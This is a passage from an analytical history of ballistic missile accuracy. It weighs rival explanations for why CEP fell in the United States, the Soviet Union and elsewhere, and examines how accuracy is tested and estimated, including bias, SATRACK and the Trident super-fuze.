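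If creep were the main cause, CEP should have fallen wherever people built inertial instruments, and it should have kept falling after sponsors lost interest. Aircraft navigation counts against this, since its error stayed at about a mile per hour of flight for twenty years.

A narrower version of the argument is that accuracy rose because of computers, which improved faster than any other part of a missile. Steering needed little computing, because Q-guidance had reduced the arithmetic to what 1950s computers could handle. Computers helped more by correcting the instruments. If a gyroscope always drifts by the same amount under the same acceleration, a computer programmed with that amount can subtract it. New Air Force software, for example, made the existing Minuteman III more accurate. While the Air Force was installing the software, The New York Review of Books reported that most people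 thought American guidance was a generation ahead of Soviet guidance.

A computer could correct for an instrument's drift only after someone had measured it. The Air Force tested its instruments, analysed its flights and paid programmers because it wanted a smaller CEP. Airlines had access to the same advances in electronics and used them to make navigation cheaper. Faster computers helped by making accuracy less expensive, but they don't account for the demand for it.

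### A state that bought what it wanted

A second explanation is that government decisions made missiles more accurate. American war plans had long targeted Soviet forces, and hitting them required accuracy once they were in silos. The United States could also afford it. Military research takes years of public money and deliberate planning, so the decisions to fund it are a reasonable place to look for the cause. If this is right, accuracy should rise only in countries whose leaders want to attack silos, and decisions about strategy should come before decisions about design.

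The broad direction fits, but the order of events in the United States fits less well. Minuteman III's accelerometers came before Schlesinger's limited nuclear options, and the Navy's missile office changed little in response to McNamara's "no cities" policy. After studying the whole history of the Navy's missiles, Spinardi concluded that the technology was "not completely out of control" but not "very much under control" either.

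A defender of the explanation can reply that leaders set the general aim and left the details to the services. That may be true, but those details included how accurate the missiles would become and how soon. An American government that wanted counterforce would probably have found a way to improve its ICBMs without Draper's laboratory, since Autonetics was available. It seems less likely that the government would have gotten thirty years of steady improvement from a service as reluctant as the Navy.

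Britain acquired an accurate missile without having wanted one. In 1980 a small cabinet committee secretly decided to buy Trident I from the United States. When the Americans moved to Trident II, Britain did too. Mort (2002), drawing on earlier work by Colin McInnes, explains why in *Building the Trident Network*. The American production lines for Trident I were due to close earlier than planned, so Britain would have had to buy its missiles early and then pay to maintain them alone. Buying Trident II avoided this but meant accepting a capability that the government had said it did not need. Ministers justified the choice by "commonality" with the United States.

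Britain therefore gained the ability to destroy silos because the United States had changed the missile it sold. Britain's four submarines could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, however accurate their missiles were. British leaders' strategy explains little about the force's accuracy. Technology creep explains more, since each government took the next available model. But the next model existed only because of the long American argument over Trident II.

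### Reacting to an estimate

The arms-race explanation is that each superpower improved its missiles because the other did. The Soviet Union put its missiles in silos, so the United States needed accuracy to threaten them. Soviet missiles then threatened American silos, and the United States responded with MX and Trident II. If this explanation is right, each improvement should follow a move by the other side, and improvements should slow down when the rival drops out.

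The dates make it unlikely that the trend began as a response to Soviet forces. Strategic Air Command asked for a larger and more accurate missile in 1971, three years before the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs. The Soviet Union had no accurate missiles at that point. American designers may have been responding to Soviet silos, but most of these were weak in the early 1970s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) reports that the silos of the main Soviet ICBMs of that period were hardened to no more than 30 psi, a tenth of the original hardness of Minuteman silos.

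The reaction is much easier to see from about 1977. Podvig compares American intelligence estimates with Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War, mainly the papers of Soviet official Vitalii Kataev. In 1974 American agencies put the CEP of the first MIRVed Soviet missiles at about 470 metres or more and expected the next generation to reach 280 metres in the early 1980s. In 1976 a panel of outside critics called Team B challenged the agencies' assessments. Later estimates for the first generation generally assumed about 400 metres.

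When the Soviet Union began testing modified missiles in October 1977, American analysts apparently mistook them for the next generation, arriving several years early, and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet figures, shown in the table, were considerably worse. The table also gives the chance that one reliable warhead would destroy a 2,000-psi silo, calculated with the formula and the 300-metre radius from the first section (280 metres for the slightly smaller warheads of the first generation).

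| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figure | Chance of destroying the silo: American estimate | Chance of destroying the silo: Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First with MIRVs, from 1974 | 400–470 m | 650–700 m | 22–29% | 10–12% |
| Modified versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m | 55–72% | 32–40% |

The calculation that alarmed Washington had Soviet missiles destroying 860 Minuteman silos. With a CEP of 370 metres, the Soviet figure for the largest of the modified missiles, the same calculation gives about 600. The Soviet Union decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983, and deployed them in 1988. According to Podvig, the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier.

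The United States was reacting to its own estimate of Soviet accuracy, which Americans disputed for partly political reasons. The estimate had large effects. In 1980 The New York Review of Books attributed a new secret targeting directive, Presidential Directive 59, to fear of Soviet accuracy and confidence in American accuracy. That August, Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the resulting planning assumptions for American ICBMs to the Naval War College.

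In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea that the United States habitually overestimated future Soviet forces and then built too much in response. He may have been right about the period he covered, but the theory he rejected describes the American response to Soviet missile accuracy a few years later fairly well. Even so, a mistaken estimate in 1977 cannot explain why Minuteman II was more accurate than Minuteman I. Soviet behaviour made American accuracy programmes easier to fund in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when several were already under way.

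### The Soviet Union's own way to accuracy

The Soviet Union is the most important comparison for MacKenzie's argument, because it had a different economy and political system and still made its missiles steadily more accurate. According to Kataev's papers, Soviet CEP fell from about 960 metres for a single-warhead missile deployed in 1971 to 220 metres in 1988. It halved about every eight years, compared with about every five in the United States. The best Soviet missile of 1988 was still less accurate than the published estimate for Minuteman III in 1983.

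Soviet engineers used somewhat different equipment. Like the Americans at Huntsville, they started with the German V-2 and added their own work. According to *Inventing Accuracy*, they supported their gyroscopes on gas fed in under pressure from outside, while Draper floated his in fluid. They also relied on external gyrocompassing, in which a separate instrument finds north before launch and passes the direction to the missile, somewhat reducing the demands on the missile's own gyroscopes.

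Soviet designers also had less capable computers and worked around this limit. A missile can "fly the wire", steering back to a stored path as in Delta Guidance. With explicit guidance, it instead calculates throughout the boost phase what velocity it needs from its current position. This requires a better computer but can handle larger departures from the plan. The American and Soviet routes to a smaller CEP therefore differed in their details.

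Some Soviet choices also show that the fall in CEP was not automatic. The mobile Topol missile entered service in 1985 with a CEP of 350 to 430 metres, no better than the silo-based missiles of 1979. Soviet leaders wanted Topol because it was hard to find. A missile fired from a vehicle is also harder to align than one in a silo, which may partly explain why Topol was no more accurate. Kataev's papers list a more ambitious option from the 1980s, a version of the heaviest missile, the R-36M2, with some warheads that would steer themselves during the final approach and achieve a CEP of 80 to 130 metres. By the usual formula, each of these 150-kiloton warheads would have had between an 81 and a 99 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo, compared with 83 per cent for the ordinary 800-kiloton warhead. The Soviet Union never deployed the guided version.

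The evidence about Soviet motives is thin. When MacKenzie wrote, Western analysts had to infer how Soviet guidance worked from satellite photographs, radar tracks and the radio signals that missiles sent during tests. He could interview the Americans who made these inferences, but he had no comparable access to the Soviet designers. Kataev's papers have since supplied good accuracy figures, but they give less detail about why anyone wanted accuracy to improve.

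Podvig reports that senior Soviet officers who spoke after the Cold War denied having sought the ability to strike first. Their testimony could be self-serving, but other evidence supports it. Around 1970, after a bitter dispute over nuclear strategy known as the "small civil war", the Soviet leadership decided to put MIRVed missiles in hardened silos so that they could survive an attack and retaliate. Yet improved accuracy was a main goal of the modified missiles that the Soviet Union began developing in 1976. That goal is consistent with the officers' account if Soviet planners wanted to destroy whatever American forces remained after a first exchange, or did not want to fall further behind the United States.

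On balance, the Soviet case weakens any claim that American institutions were necessary for missile accuracy. It also weakens the idea that accuracy follows a single natural path, because Soviet accuracy improved at a different speed and by different methods, and the Soviet Union passed over a large improvement within its reach. We cannot tell whether Soviet laboratories promoted accuracy to their sponsors as Draper did, because nobody has written a history of them from the same kind of interviews and documents.

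### France, China and the size of the force

France and China also built long-range missiles in the 1970s and 1980s, but they did not seek the accuracy needed to destroy missile silos. *Inventing Accuracy* attributes this to their doctrines, their resources and the size of their forces. A country with a few dozen warheads cannot destroy more than a thousand silos even if every warhead hits its target. France threatened to do more damage to Soviet cities than conquering France would be worth, and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Unofficial estimates put the typical miss distance of both countries' missiles in this period at several hundred metres to a kilometre or more.

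Lack of skill probably explains part of the difference for China, but it explains less for France. The French company SAGEM, which made guidance systems for the country's missiles, was experienced in inertial navigation. France could probably have made its missiles more accurate sooner if it had been willing to pay.

This comparison best fits the state-purpose explanation, since the countries that could use accuracy for counterforce pursued it, while France and China, which could not, didn't. The comparison is harder to reconcile with the strong form of creep. A defender of creep could reply that France and China were only ten or twenty years behind, and the later record gives this some support. Unofficial estimates put the accuracy of France's present submarine missile, the M51, at about 150 to 200 metres, although France still has no plan to disarm an opponent. Once a country's own industry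 can supply precise instruments, its engineers may adopt them for small benefits, such as using a smaller warhead against a given target.

### Competition that selects the better weapon

Military-economic adaptationism, a more sophisticated form of determinism, holds that competition between states limits how far technology can depart from what works. Many designs and institutions may be possible at first, but states that choose badly lose wars, wealth or influence, and the survivors copy what succeeded. On this view, personalities and rivalries matter a good deal over short periods and within single organisations, as MacKenzie says, but their effects average out over decades and between great powers. If Draper had failed, someone else would have built accurate missiles, and if the United States had refused them, the Soviet Union would have had an advantage that eventually forced it to change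 course.

The theory predicts that great powers under similar pressure will end up with similar capabilities by different means. The two superpowers fit this prediction well. The theory can also account for France and China, because a state that can't compete for counterforce capability is under little pressure to try.

The argument that military competition forces accuracy to improve is weak here because nobody has ever fought a war with ICBMs. With other weapons, battle shows which are better, and a country that kept its cavalry after the machine gun arrived suffered for it. No country has lost territory or influence because its missiles missed by a kilometre, and France and China kept their independence with inaccurate ones. The US Navy's early submarine missiles could not hit silos, yet they were probably the country's most useful deterrent.

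Support for accurate missiles therefore depended on budget debates and calculations about hypothetical wars. Strategic Air Command, the laboratories and the intelligence agencies took part in the debates and made the calculations. Competition does explain why giving up accuracy unilaterally looked dangerous to officials in both countries. Whether it was dangerous depends on how a leader would behave after losing some silos, which is disputed and which no experience has settled.

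### Winner's objection

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner objected to social constructivism, the approach MacKenzie represents, which explains technologies by the choices of the groups involved. He argued that its scholars describe how a machine came about but neglect its effects on people, and that they overlook groups nobody consulted. He also argued that they tend to miss the deeper economic and cultural forces that determine who takes part, and that they avoid judging whether the result was good. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* calls an earlier version of this critique influential and builds its own critique on it.

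Deeper forces are another rival explanation for the rise in missile accuracy. MacKenzie interviewed engineers, officers and former Secretaries of Defense, so such people are naturally prominent in his account. If a permanent arms industry and a large peacetime military budget were the real causes, replacing Draper with someone else, or even moving the ICBMs to another service, might have changed little, because the same money would have attracted other people eager to spend it on accuracy.

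This is partly right. Several laboratories were ready to build inertial instruments, and all of them depended on military contracts. But a large budget alone does not determine what gets bought. The Navy spent its share on range, quiet submarines and reliable delivery. Winner's other charges fit MacKenzie less well. *Inventing Accuracy* deals throughout with the danger of accurate missiles, and MacKenzie plainly hoped that people might undo them.

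Mort comes closer to answering the objection about people whom nobody consulted. She reconstructs the campaign of the Barrow Alternative Employment Committee, a group of workers at the English shipyard that built Britain's Trident submarines. They wanted the yard to make something else and described the alternatives in a report, *Oceans of Work*. Their campaign failed, and the people who decided which missile to buy did not have to listen to it. A history that followed only the successful participants would leave out that some of the people building the system thought it avoidable.

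### When the Soviet Union disappeared

The end of the Cold War removed much of the Air Force's reason to seek a missile more accurate than MX. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and military budgets fell. Electronics, meanwhile, continued to improve. If the number of components on a chip doubled every two years, it rose more than a hundred thousandfold between 1990 and 2025.

If CEP had kept halving every five years, it would have fallen from 90 metres in 1986 to about 35 centimetres in 2026. No country has a missile nearly that accurate, and the best published estimates for American long-range missiles are still around 100 metres.

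Between 2002 and 2005 the United States retired its 50 MX missiles, the most accurate ICBMs it had. It kept the older, less accurate Minuteman III and moved some of the MX warheads to it. It did this even though START II, the 1993 treaty with Russia that would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, never came into force. Cost, arms control and the absence of an urgent target mattered more than accuracy.

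From the late 1990s the Air Force spent about a decade replacing the ageing electronics in Minuteman III's guidance sets. It presented this Guidance Replacement Program mainly as a way to keep the missiles reliable, although some published accounts said it would also bring Minuteman III close to the accuracy of MX. Estimates of the missile's accuracy since then range from 100 to 200 metres, compared with 185 metres in 1983, so the gain may have been substantial or close to nothing.

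The Navy has similarly extended the life of Trident II. Since 2017 submarines have carried missiles with a rebuilt guidance system, again designed by Draper's laboratory, and the Navy plans a second extension to keep Trident in service into the 2080s. The laboratory has said that the new system makes the missile more accurate, but no official figure is public.

Creep, where replacement parts happen to be better, may have produced some of these gains, which were small at best. Scatter during re-entry also limits how accurate an unguided warhead can be. Engineers knew how to overcome this limit by guiding the warhead. In 1983 the US Army had deployed the medium-range Pershing II, whose warhead compared the ground below it with a stored radar image and steered towards its target. In the early 2000s the Navy proposed giving Trident warheads satellite navigation and movable flaps, for a CEP of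 about ten metres, but Congress declined to fund it.

The long plateau after 1990 is the strongest evidence against any explanation in which accuracy improves on its own. It distinguishes less clearly between MacKenzie's account and the others. Whether accuracy had depended on the need to hit a main target, on superpower rivalry or on institutions with sponsors, we would expect progress to slow once the target, the rival or the sponsors were gone. The timing slightly favors MacKenzie's account, because the slowdown began before the Soviet Union collapsed, when the people in charge of guidance were already losing faith in further progress.

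### A fuze in place of better guidance

Although CEP hardly changed, American submarine missiles became much better at destroying silos. In 2017 Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the improvement came from a new fuze, the device that controls when a warhead explodes. The Navy had fitted it to its 100-kiloton Trident warheads during a refurbishment that began to reach the fleet in 2009.

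A warhead can destroy a silo by exploding anywhere inside a dome-shaped region around it. Because a warhead comes down at a slant, one that is going to land beyond the silo may first pass through the upper part of the dome. An ordinary fuze, set for the ground or a fixed low height, detonates it beyond the silo. The new fuze measures the warhead's height while it is still above the atmosphere and compares it with the planned height at that moment. If the warhead is too high, it will land long, so the fuze detonates it earlier, inside the dome. The fuze cannot correct for warheads that fall short, but planners can reduce their number by aiming slightly beyond the silo. It also cannot correct for warheads that are off to one side.

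Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol estimated that with a CEP of 100 metres the new fuze raises the chance of destroying a silo hardened to 10,000 psi from about 50 per cent to about 86. The formula from the first section gives the same starting point. A half-megaton warhead has to explode within about 170 metres of such a silo, so a 100-kiloton warhead has to explode within about 170 × (0.2)^(1/3), or 99 metres. With a CEP of 100 metres, half the warheads do so. To reach 86 per cent by better guidance alone, the Navy would have had to reduce the CEP to about 59 metres:

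CEP = 99 / √(ln 0.14 / ln 0.5) ≈ 59 m

The fuze multiplies lethality by (100/59)², or nearly three, which agrees with the three analysts' estimate of roughly three. They also estimated that all American submarine warheads could threaten hard targets by 2017, up from only about a fifth ten years earlier.

Somebody in the Navy had identified the benefit of this change and asked for it. In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who then ran the Navy's missile office, said publicly that a changed fuze would let the small warhead meet the hard-target requirement originally set for Trident II. His office had once avoided targeting silos but was now looking for cheap ways to destroy more of them. The work was part of a programme to extend the warhead's life, and few people outside the field noticed it for years. It is a good example of what Shapley meant by creep, because a modest technical change had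 large strategic effects without much debate.

The fuze also complicates the claim that the trend ended in the 1980s. CEP, which observers had treated as the measure of progress, stopped improving then, but the chance of destroying a silo kept rising through changes to a part of the warhead that had received little attention. Critics who had objected to the guidance of earlier missiles had less to object to, since the guidance was the same.

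### Sentinel and the new silos

The Air Force is developing an ICBM called Sentinel to replace Minuteman III. In 2020, when it awarded the main contract to Northrop Grumman, its officials promised "increased accuracy" along with longer range and better reliability. No accuracy figure is public. The case for replacing Minuteman III has rested more on its age than on its accuracy. By 2024 Sentinel's estimated cost had risen to about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in September 2025 that the Air Force might have to keep Minuteman III until 2050.

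If Sentinel arrives with a much smaller CEP, that will be weak evidence that creep was only interrupted. The Air Force specified greater accuracy, as it had for MX, and it would be surprising if such an expensive new missile were less accurate than one designed in the 1960s. Anyone who accepts MacKenzie's account should be more interested in how accurate the Air Force thought Sentinel had to be, and who persuaded it, but those documents are classified.

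Information about Russian missiles has become worse since 1991. Kataev's papers give no CEP for Topol-M, which entered service in 1997. Unofficial estimates for its successor, Yars, range from about 150 to 250 metres. If the true figure is 200 metres and each warhead has a yield of 100 kilotons, which is also uncertain, one warhead has about a 41 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo. That is half the chance for the R-36M2 of 1988. Russia seems to have put more effort into missiles that are hard to find and warheads that can evade defences. This fits a country that wants to be sure it can retaliate, but a comparison between an archive figure and a set of guesses is weak evidence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range missiles, was also one of the few official sources of data about them, and it expired in February 2026.

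For decades China kept a small number of ICBMs with poor accuracy, while its shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads became extremely precise. The shorter-range missiles were meant to hit runways, bases and ships, and would have been useless if they missed by several hundred metres. This again shows that accuracy improves where somebody has a use for it. The US Defense Department has since described the intermediate-range DF-26, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, as the first Chinese missile capable of precise nuclear strikes.

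China has also built more than 300 new ICBM silos, and the Defense Department estimated in its 2025 report on Chinese forces that more than 100 of them held missiles. Accuracy estimates for China's newest ICBMs range from roughly 100 metres to several times that. If the lower figure is right, China has come close to American accuracy within one generation of missiles. That could be because its leaders now want to threaten American silos, because its engineers reused guidance from the conventional missiles, or because they think a smaller warhead has to land closer to its target. The main explanations all predict the same accuracy here, so only Chinese planning documents, or interviews like those MacKenzie conducted in the United States, could show which is correct.

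## How does anyone know how accurate a missile is?

Even the US Air Force has to infer the wartime CEP of its own missiles from laboratory measurements, a few dozen test launches and a mathematical model that connects them. In the early 1980s, critics of the MX attacked the model, arguing that American missiles flying north towards the Soviet Union might all land to one side of their targets, and that tests over the Pacific would never reveal the error.

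### On the test bench

Engineers start by testing the individual instruments. They fix a gyroscope to a table and record how far it drifts. The gyroscope also registers the Earth's rotation of 15 degrees an hour, which they have to subtract, and they can subtract it accurately only if the table is accurately aligned. For a gyroscope that drifts 0.01 degrees an hour, an alignment error of 0.04 degrees can produce a false reading as large as the drift. For one as good as the MX sphere was said to be, they would have to align the table to about a fifth of a second of arc. *Inventing Accuracy* argues that even a gyroscope's drift is open to dispute, because measuring it requires assumptions about the test.

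Adding up the errors of all the components gives a rough CEP. According to Bunn and Tsipis, it can only be rough because laboratories can't realistically reproduce re-entry, or the way the instruments affect one another while a rocket engine shakes them, so testing these requires complete flights.

### From California to Kwajalein

The US Air Force tests its ICBMs by firing them from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to Kwajalein, a coral atoll about 6,800 kilometres away in the Marshall Islands. According to Bunn and Tsipis, it picks a missile at random and has the missile's crew make it ready to fire in its own silo. If they can't, the test counts as a failure for that missile. Otherwise technicians take the missile to Vandenberg and replace its warheads with radio equipment, and a randomly chosen crew launches it.

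During the flight the missile broadcasts telemetry, a stream of readings on its thrust, vibration and the behaviour of its guidance instruments. Radars and telescopes track it from both ends of its path. *The TRADEX Multitarget Tracker* (Meurer, 1992) describes equipment that lets one radar at Kwajalein track re-entry vehicles, decoys, spent stages and debris at once, starting in mid-course. Analysts then spend several months studying the data.

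A missile often cost more than $10 million in 1983, so tests were few. A new American ICBM typically had 25 to 30 at the start of its deployment and five to ten a year after that. If n shots scatter independently and evenly in all directions, the standard error of the measured CEP is roughly

CEP / (2√n)

With 25 test shots, the standard error of the measured CEP is 10 per cent. If the tests give a CEP of 200 metres, the true figure probably lies within two standard errors of that, between 160 and 240 metres.

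The same 25 shots would locate the average point of impact to within about 35 metres in each direction. That is enough to expose any large bias, meaning an offset shared by all the shots, on the route to Kwajalein. But a thousand more shots on that route would reveal little about the bias on a different one.

The Air Force had trouble getting any closer to wartime conditions. A missile launched from a silo in Montana drops its first stage on somebody's land, and in 1974 Congress refused to pay for a series of such launches. Even those missiles would have flown west to the Pacific, rather than over the North Pole toward the Soviet Union as they would in a war.

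### The route nobody had flown

In November 1980 The New York Review of Books took up the "bias factor", which specialists had discussed semi-secretly for a decade. Its main source was the physicist Richard Garwin, who had also criticised the window of vulnerability. Garwin explained that engineers look at where each test shot lands and adjust the gyroscopes and accelerometers until the shots fall in the right area. When they fire a new model, or the same model over a slightly different range, the bias changes, and he said nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand. In a war, both sides would be firing in a new direction, without test shots to correct the bias.

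Adjusting a missile to suit its test range can hide errors that cancel each other out there. Suppose that on the way to Kwajalein a faulty accelerometer carries warheads 200 metres too far and a mistake in the gravity map brings them 200 metres back, so the tests look perfect. On a northern route the gravity error might push the other way, and every warhead would land 400 metres beyond its target.

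Anderson (1981), an engineer at the University of Minnesota, made a similar argument in "First Strike", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He gave inaccuracy as one reason to doubt that a disarming attack would work. He also feared that the Reagan administration would judge the danger by intuition and ideology instead of technical assessment.

The critics could also quote James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense. In March 1974 he told a Senate subcommittee, in secret testimony that was later declassified, that neither side could know the real-world accuracy of its missiles, because flights from the western test range were of little help in predicting flights to the Soviet Union. He said that with any loss of accuracy in wartime, "American counter-force capability goes to the dogs very quickly".

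Colonel Alan MacLaren, who worked in the office responsible for strategic systems, answered for the Pentagon. He told The New York Review of Books that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right", and that the Air Force understood them well enough to destroy silos.

MacLaren had a good case on gravity. By the error budget given earlier, a gravity map would have to be wrong by about 28 millionths of a g throughout the boost phase to shift the impact by 300 metres. An American missile's boost is largely over or near American territory, where surveyors can measure gravity directly. They have to rely mainly on satellites over the Arctic, but by then the missile is hundreds of kilometres up, where the irregularities are weaker. Gravity errors could plausibly cause a bias of several tens of metres, but one of several hundred seems unlikely.

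The atmosphere is harder to dismiss, because all the warheads aimed at one missile field fall through the same weather. The New York Review of Books cited a calculation in which a jet stream of 180 knots blew a warhead 1,065 feet (325 metres) off course. That figure assumes a drag coefficient of 0.4, which is high for the slender re-entry vehicles of the time, so the real drift would have been smaller. Planners could also correct for forecast winds, but not for errors in the forecast.

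Garwin's most damaging claim was that nobody could predict the bias on a new range. The Air Force could have tested this in public by announcing a prediction and then flying the missile, but it kept its results secret. Garwin had shown only that a large bias was possible, and the article went further when it called the premises of the MX programme "expensively and dangerously misleading". No missile had flown a polar route, so nobody had published a measurement of the bias there.

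The argument had little chance to influence the decision to build the MX. Holland and Hoover, who studied the controversy over where to base the missile, found that bias became prominent only in 1981 and 1982, very late in the debate.

### How large a bias would matter?

Bunn and Tsipis moved the dispute forward in 1983 by estimating that a bias had to reach roughly 100 metres before it made a difference. A smaller bias would barely reduce the effectiveness of an attack on 2,000-psi silos, because a half-megaton warhead destroys such a silo from 300 metres away.

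We can check this by moving the centre of the bell curve away from the silo and recalculating the chance that a warhead lands within 300 metres. The table uses Bunn and Tsipis's version of CEP, which leaves out bias.

| Bias | Chance of destroying the silo, CEP 250 m | Chance of destroying the silo, CEP 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 99.8% |
| 100 m | 59% | 98% |
| 200 m | 49% | 84% |
| 300 m | 35% | 44% |
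| 400 m | 21% | 10% |

With a bias of 400 metres, the more precise missile does worse, because its warheads land in a tight cluster beside the silo, while the other missile's warheads scatter widely enough that some hit by chance. Improving the gyroscopes would not help an attacker if the bias came from the weather or from errors in the map.

Bias also leaves an attacker less sure of the outcome than ordinary scatter does. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, random errors tend to average out, so a planner can predict the overall result quite well. An error that every warhead shares does not average out, and Bunn and Tsipis compared it with a roll of two dice, where nobody would be astonished to see a two or a twelve. They expected peacetime testing to remove the most significant biases in the guidance system, but they did not think a planner could rule out a bias of well over 100 metres caused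 by gravity, winds or an error in the target's location.

If the attack that worried Washington had had a bias of 300 metres, two reliable warheads per silo would have destroyed 57 per cent of the Minuteman force, or 570 missiles, instead of 86 per cent. The critics therefore had a strong argument that no sensible leader would risk a country on such an attack, and a weaker one that it would fail. The first argument is reassuring only if the attacker's planners have thought of it too.

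### Finding the cause of a miss

During this dispute, the Navy's missile office, which in 1973 could not explain why its missiles missed, was developing a better way to learn from test flights. Thompson, Levy and Westerfield recall in *The SATRACK System* (1998) that engineers had evaluated Polaris and Poseidon by "shoot and score", comparing where the missiles landed with what the designers' models predicted. A missile could score well because its errors cancelled out, so this method was not enough for a more accurate missile.

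The three authors worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which proposed an alternative called SATRACK. The test missile picks up signals from navigation satellites, shifts them to another frequency and rebroadcasts them to a ground station along with its telemetry. After the flight, analysts use the telemetry to work out what the guidance instruments measured. They then calculate which satellite signals the missile would have received if those measurements were right, and compare these with the signals it did receive. The phase of the radio waves reveals changes in distance of a few millimetres, so even small guidance errors can be detected.

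A statistical procedure called a Kalman filter divides the discrepancy among the possible causes. It combines what engineers believed before the flight with what the flight showed, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. For a single error, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K = σ_old² / (σ_old² + σ_meas²)

The two σs are the uncertainties of the old estimate and of the measurement. Suppose that laboratory tests put an accelerometer's error at zero, plus or minus 5 millionths of a g, and the flight data indicate 8, also plus or minus 5. K is then one half, and the new estimate is 4. If the laboratory had claimed an uncertainty of only 1, the same flight would have moved the estimate to just 0.3. An overconfident laboratory could therefore hide a real fault for many flights, and the result would depend more on what the laboratory believed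 if there were fewer flights. One safeguard, described by Thompson and colleagues, is to check each result against independent measurements such as the point of impact.

No single trajectory exposes every kind of error, so analysts combine many flights into one model of the guidance system, which planners use when assigning targets. According to Simkins (2018), in *The Satellite Missile Tracking (SATRACK) System*, the Navy wanted the programme to isolate the causes of inaccuracy in each test, estimate systematic and random errors separately across the fleet, and predict performance on untested trajectories with a stated level of confidence.

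That answers much of Garwin's objection. If engineers know the accelerometer's error itself, not just its effect at Kwajalein, they can calculate its effect on a flight to Siberia. But they can do this only for errors included in the model, and the weather over the target on the day of a war will always be a guess.

The critics of 1980 were attacking weaker evidence than the Navy has today. The first SATRACK was a trial system for Trident I, and the version built for Trident II began operating in 1987. Simkins reports that the laboratory later extended the method to the Air Force's MX and Minuteman.

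Outsiders can now do some of this work. Arthur and Kemp (2025), in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, simulate complete trajectories many times with randomly varied errors to separate the effects of gravity, the atmosphere and the instruments. Such a simulation could estimate the bias on a polar route without a test flight, but it would still need someone's figures for the accuracy of the instruments and gravity maps.

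### Two figures for one Soviet missile

American intelligence analysts had a harder task with Soviet missiles. They could track warheads as they came down and intercept some of the telemetry, but they had to guess where the Soviet engineers had aimed. An analyst who takes the middle of a cluster of impacts as the aim point can measure the scatter but not the bias.

Distance was also a problem because, according to Bunn and Tsipis, the Soviet Union flew most of its tests over 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. By the equation for a coasting body, an extra metre per second at engine cut-off moves the point of impact about 3.3 kilometres over the shorter distance and about 5.9 over the longer one. Analysts therefore had to scale up what they observed by amounts that depended on which errors they thought were responsible.

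Estimates of the accuracy of the SS-19, a Soviet ICBM with six warheads, differed widely. In 1983 Bunn and Tsipis used an estimated CEP of 250 metres for its latest version. In 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the CEP at 325 yards, while the Central Intelligence Agency put it at 435 yards. The table gives the chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo, assuming reliable warheads with a destruction radius of 300 metres. The last row repeats the Soviet figures that Podvig reported for this generation of missiles.

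| Estimate for the SS-19 | CEP | One warhead | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by Bunn and Tsipis, 1983 | 250 m | 63% | 86% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1985 | 325 yards (297 m) | 51% | 76% |
| Central Intelligence Agency, 1985 | 435 yards (398 m) | 33% | 55% |
| Soviet documents | 350–400 m | 32–40% | 54–64% |

Against 1,000 Minuteman silos, the difference between the two agencies' estimates amounts to about 210 missiles. The agencies belonged to the same government and had access to much the same intelligence, but they disagreed about whether a single Soviet warhead was more likely than not to destroy its target. By 1985, though, the United States had already committed itself to the MX and Trident II.

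### The certainty trough

*Inventing Accuracy* describes a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty about such figures is lowest at a middle distance from the laboratory. The people who produce the figures are fairly uncertain, because they know which assumptions went into them. People who are committed to the weapon but only use the figures, such as programme managers and officers, are much more confident. Doubt rises again among those who distrust the institutions involved or prefer a different weapon.

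The Air Force's Minuteman programme is a good example of the dip. According to a memoir by the Pentagon official Ernest Fitzgerald, quoted in The New York Review of Books, Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank took over the programme in 1966 and was told in briefings that there were no problems. He later admitted to a meeting at the Pentagon that about 40 per cent of the new Minuteman II missiles were out of action because their guidance had failed. The people repairing those missiles were almost certainly less confident than the people giving the briefings.

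The critics of MX shared the far end of the curve with Senator Barry Goldwater and General Curtis LeMay, who both favoured bombers and had questioned in the 1960s whether missiles would work at all. The United States has only once fired a ballistic missile from a submarine and exploded its nuclear warhead at the target, in the Frigate Bird test of May 1962, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty ruled out a repeat the following year. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, highlights MacKenzie's observation that people used the same uncertainty about guidance to argue for manned bombers, larger warheads, radio guidance and the cancellation of MX.

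Some people do not fit the trough. Schlesinger was clearly a committed user, yet he gave the Senate the bleakest assessment of all, perhaps because he was asking Congress for more accurate missiles and needed to reassure senators that they would not make a first strike possible. The SATRACK engineers, who produced the knowledge, sound very confident in print. But they were writing in their own laboratory's journal, and they may have been franker in the interviews and conversations that MacKenzie relied on. MacKenzie sketched the trough from interviews and one controversy, and nobody has measured it. It is most useful as a warning against assuming that engineers are as confident as their managers.

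It also cannot settle who is right. Engineers may worry about errors that turn out to be tiny, and a biased critic may be correct. Loukissas complains that MacKenzie argues his readers out of determinism but leaves them with relativism. He asks why anyone should believe MacKenzie's own claims if social pressures shape every technical fact.

MacKenzie calls a missile's accuracy figure, its CEP, "constructed" because people had to work to produce it, not because they made it up. They chose the test range, built the radars, decided which errors to model and persuaded others to accept the result, and they could have acted differently at each step. He accepts that the material world limits what they can claim, since a warhead that lands 500 metres from its target has missed, whatever the model predicted.

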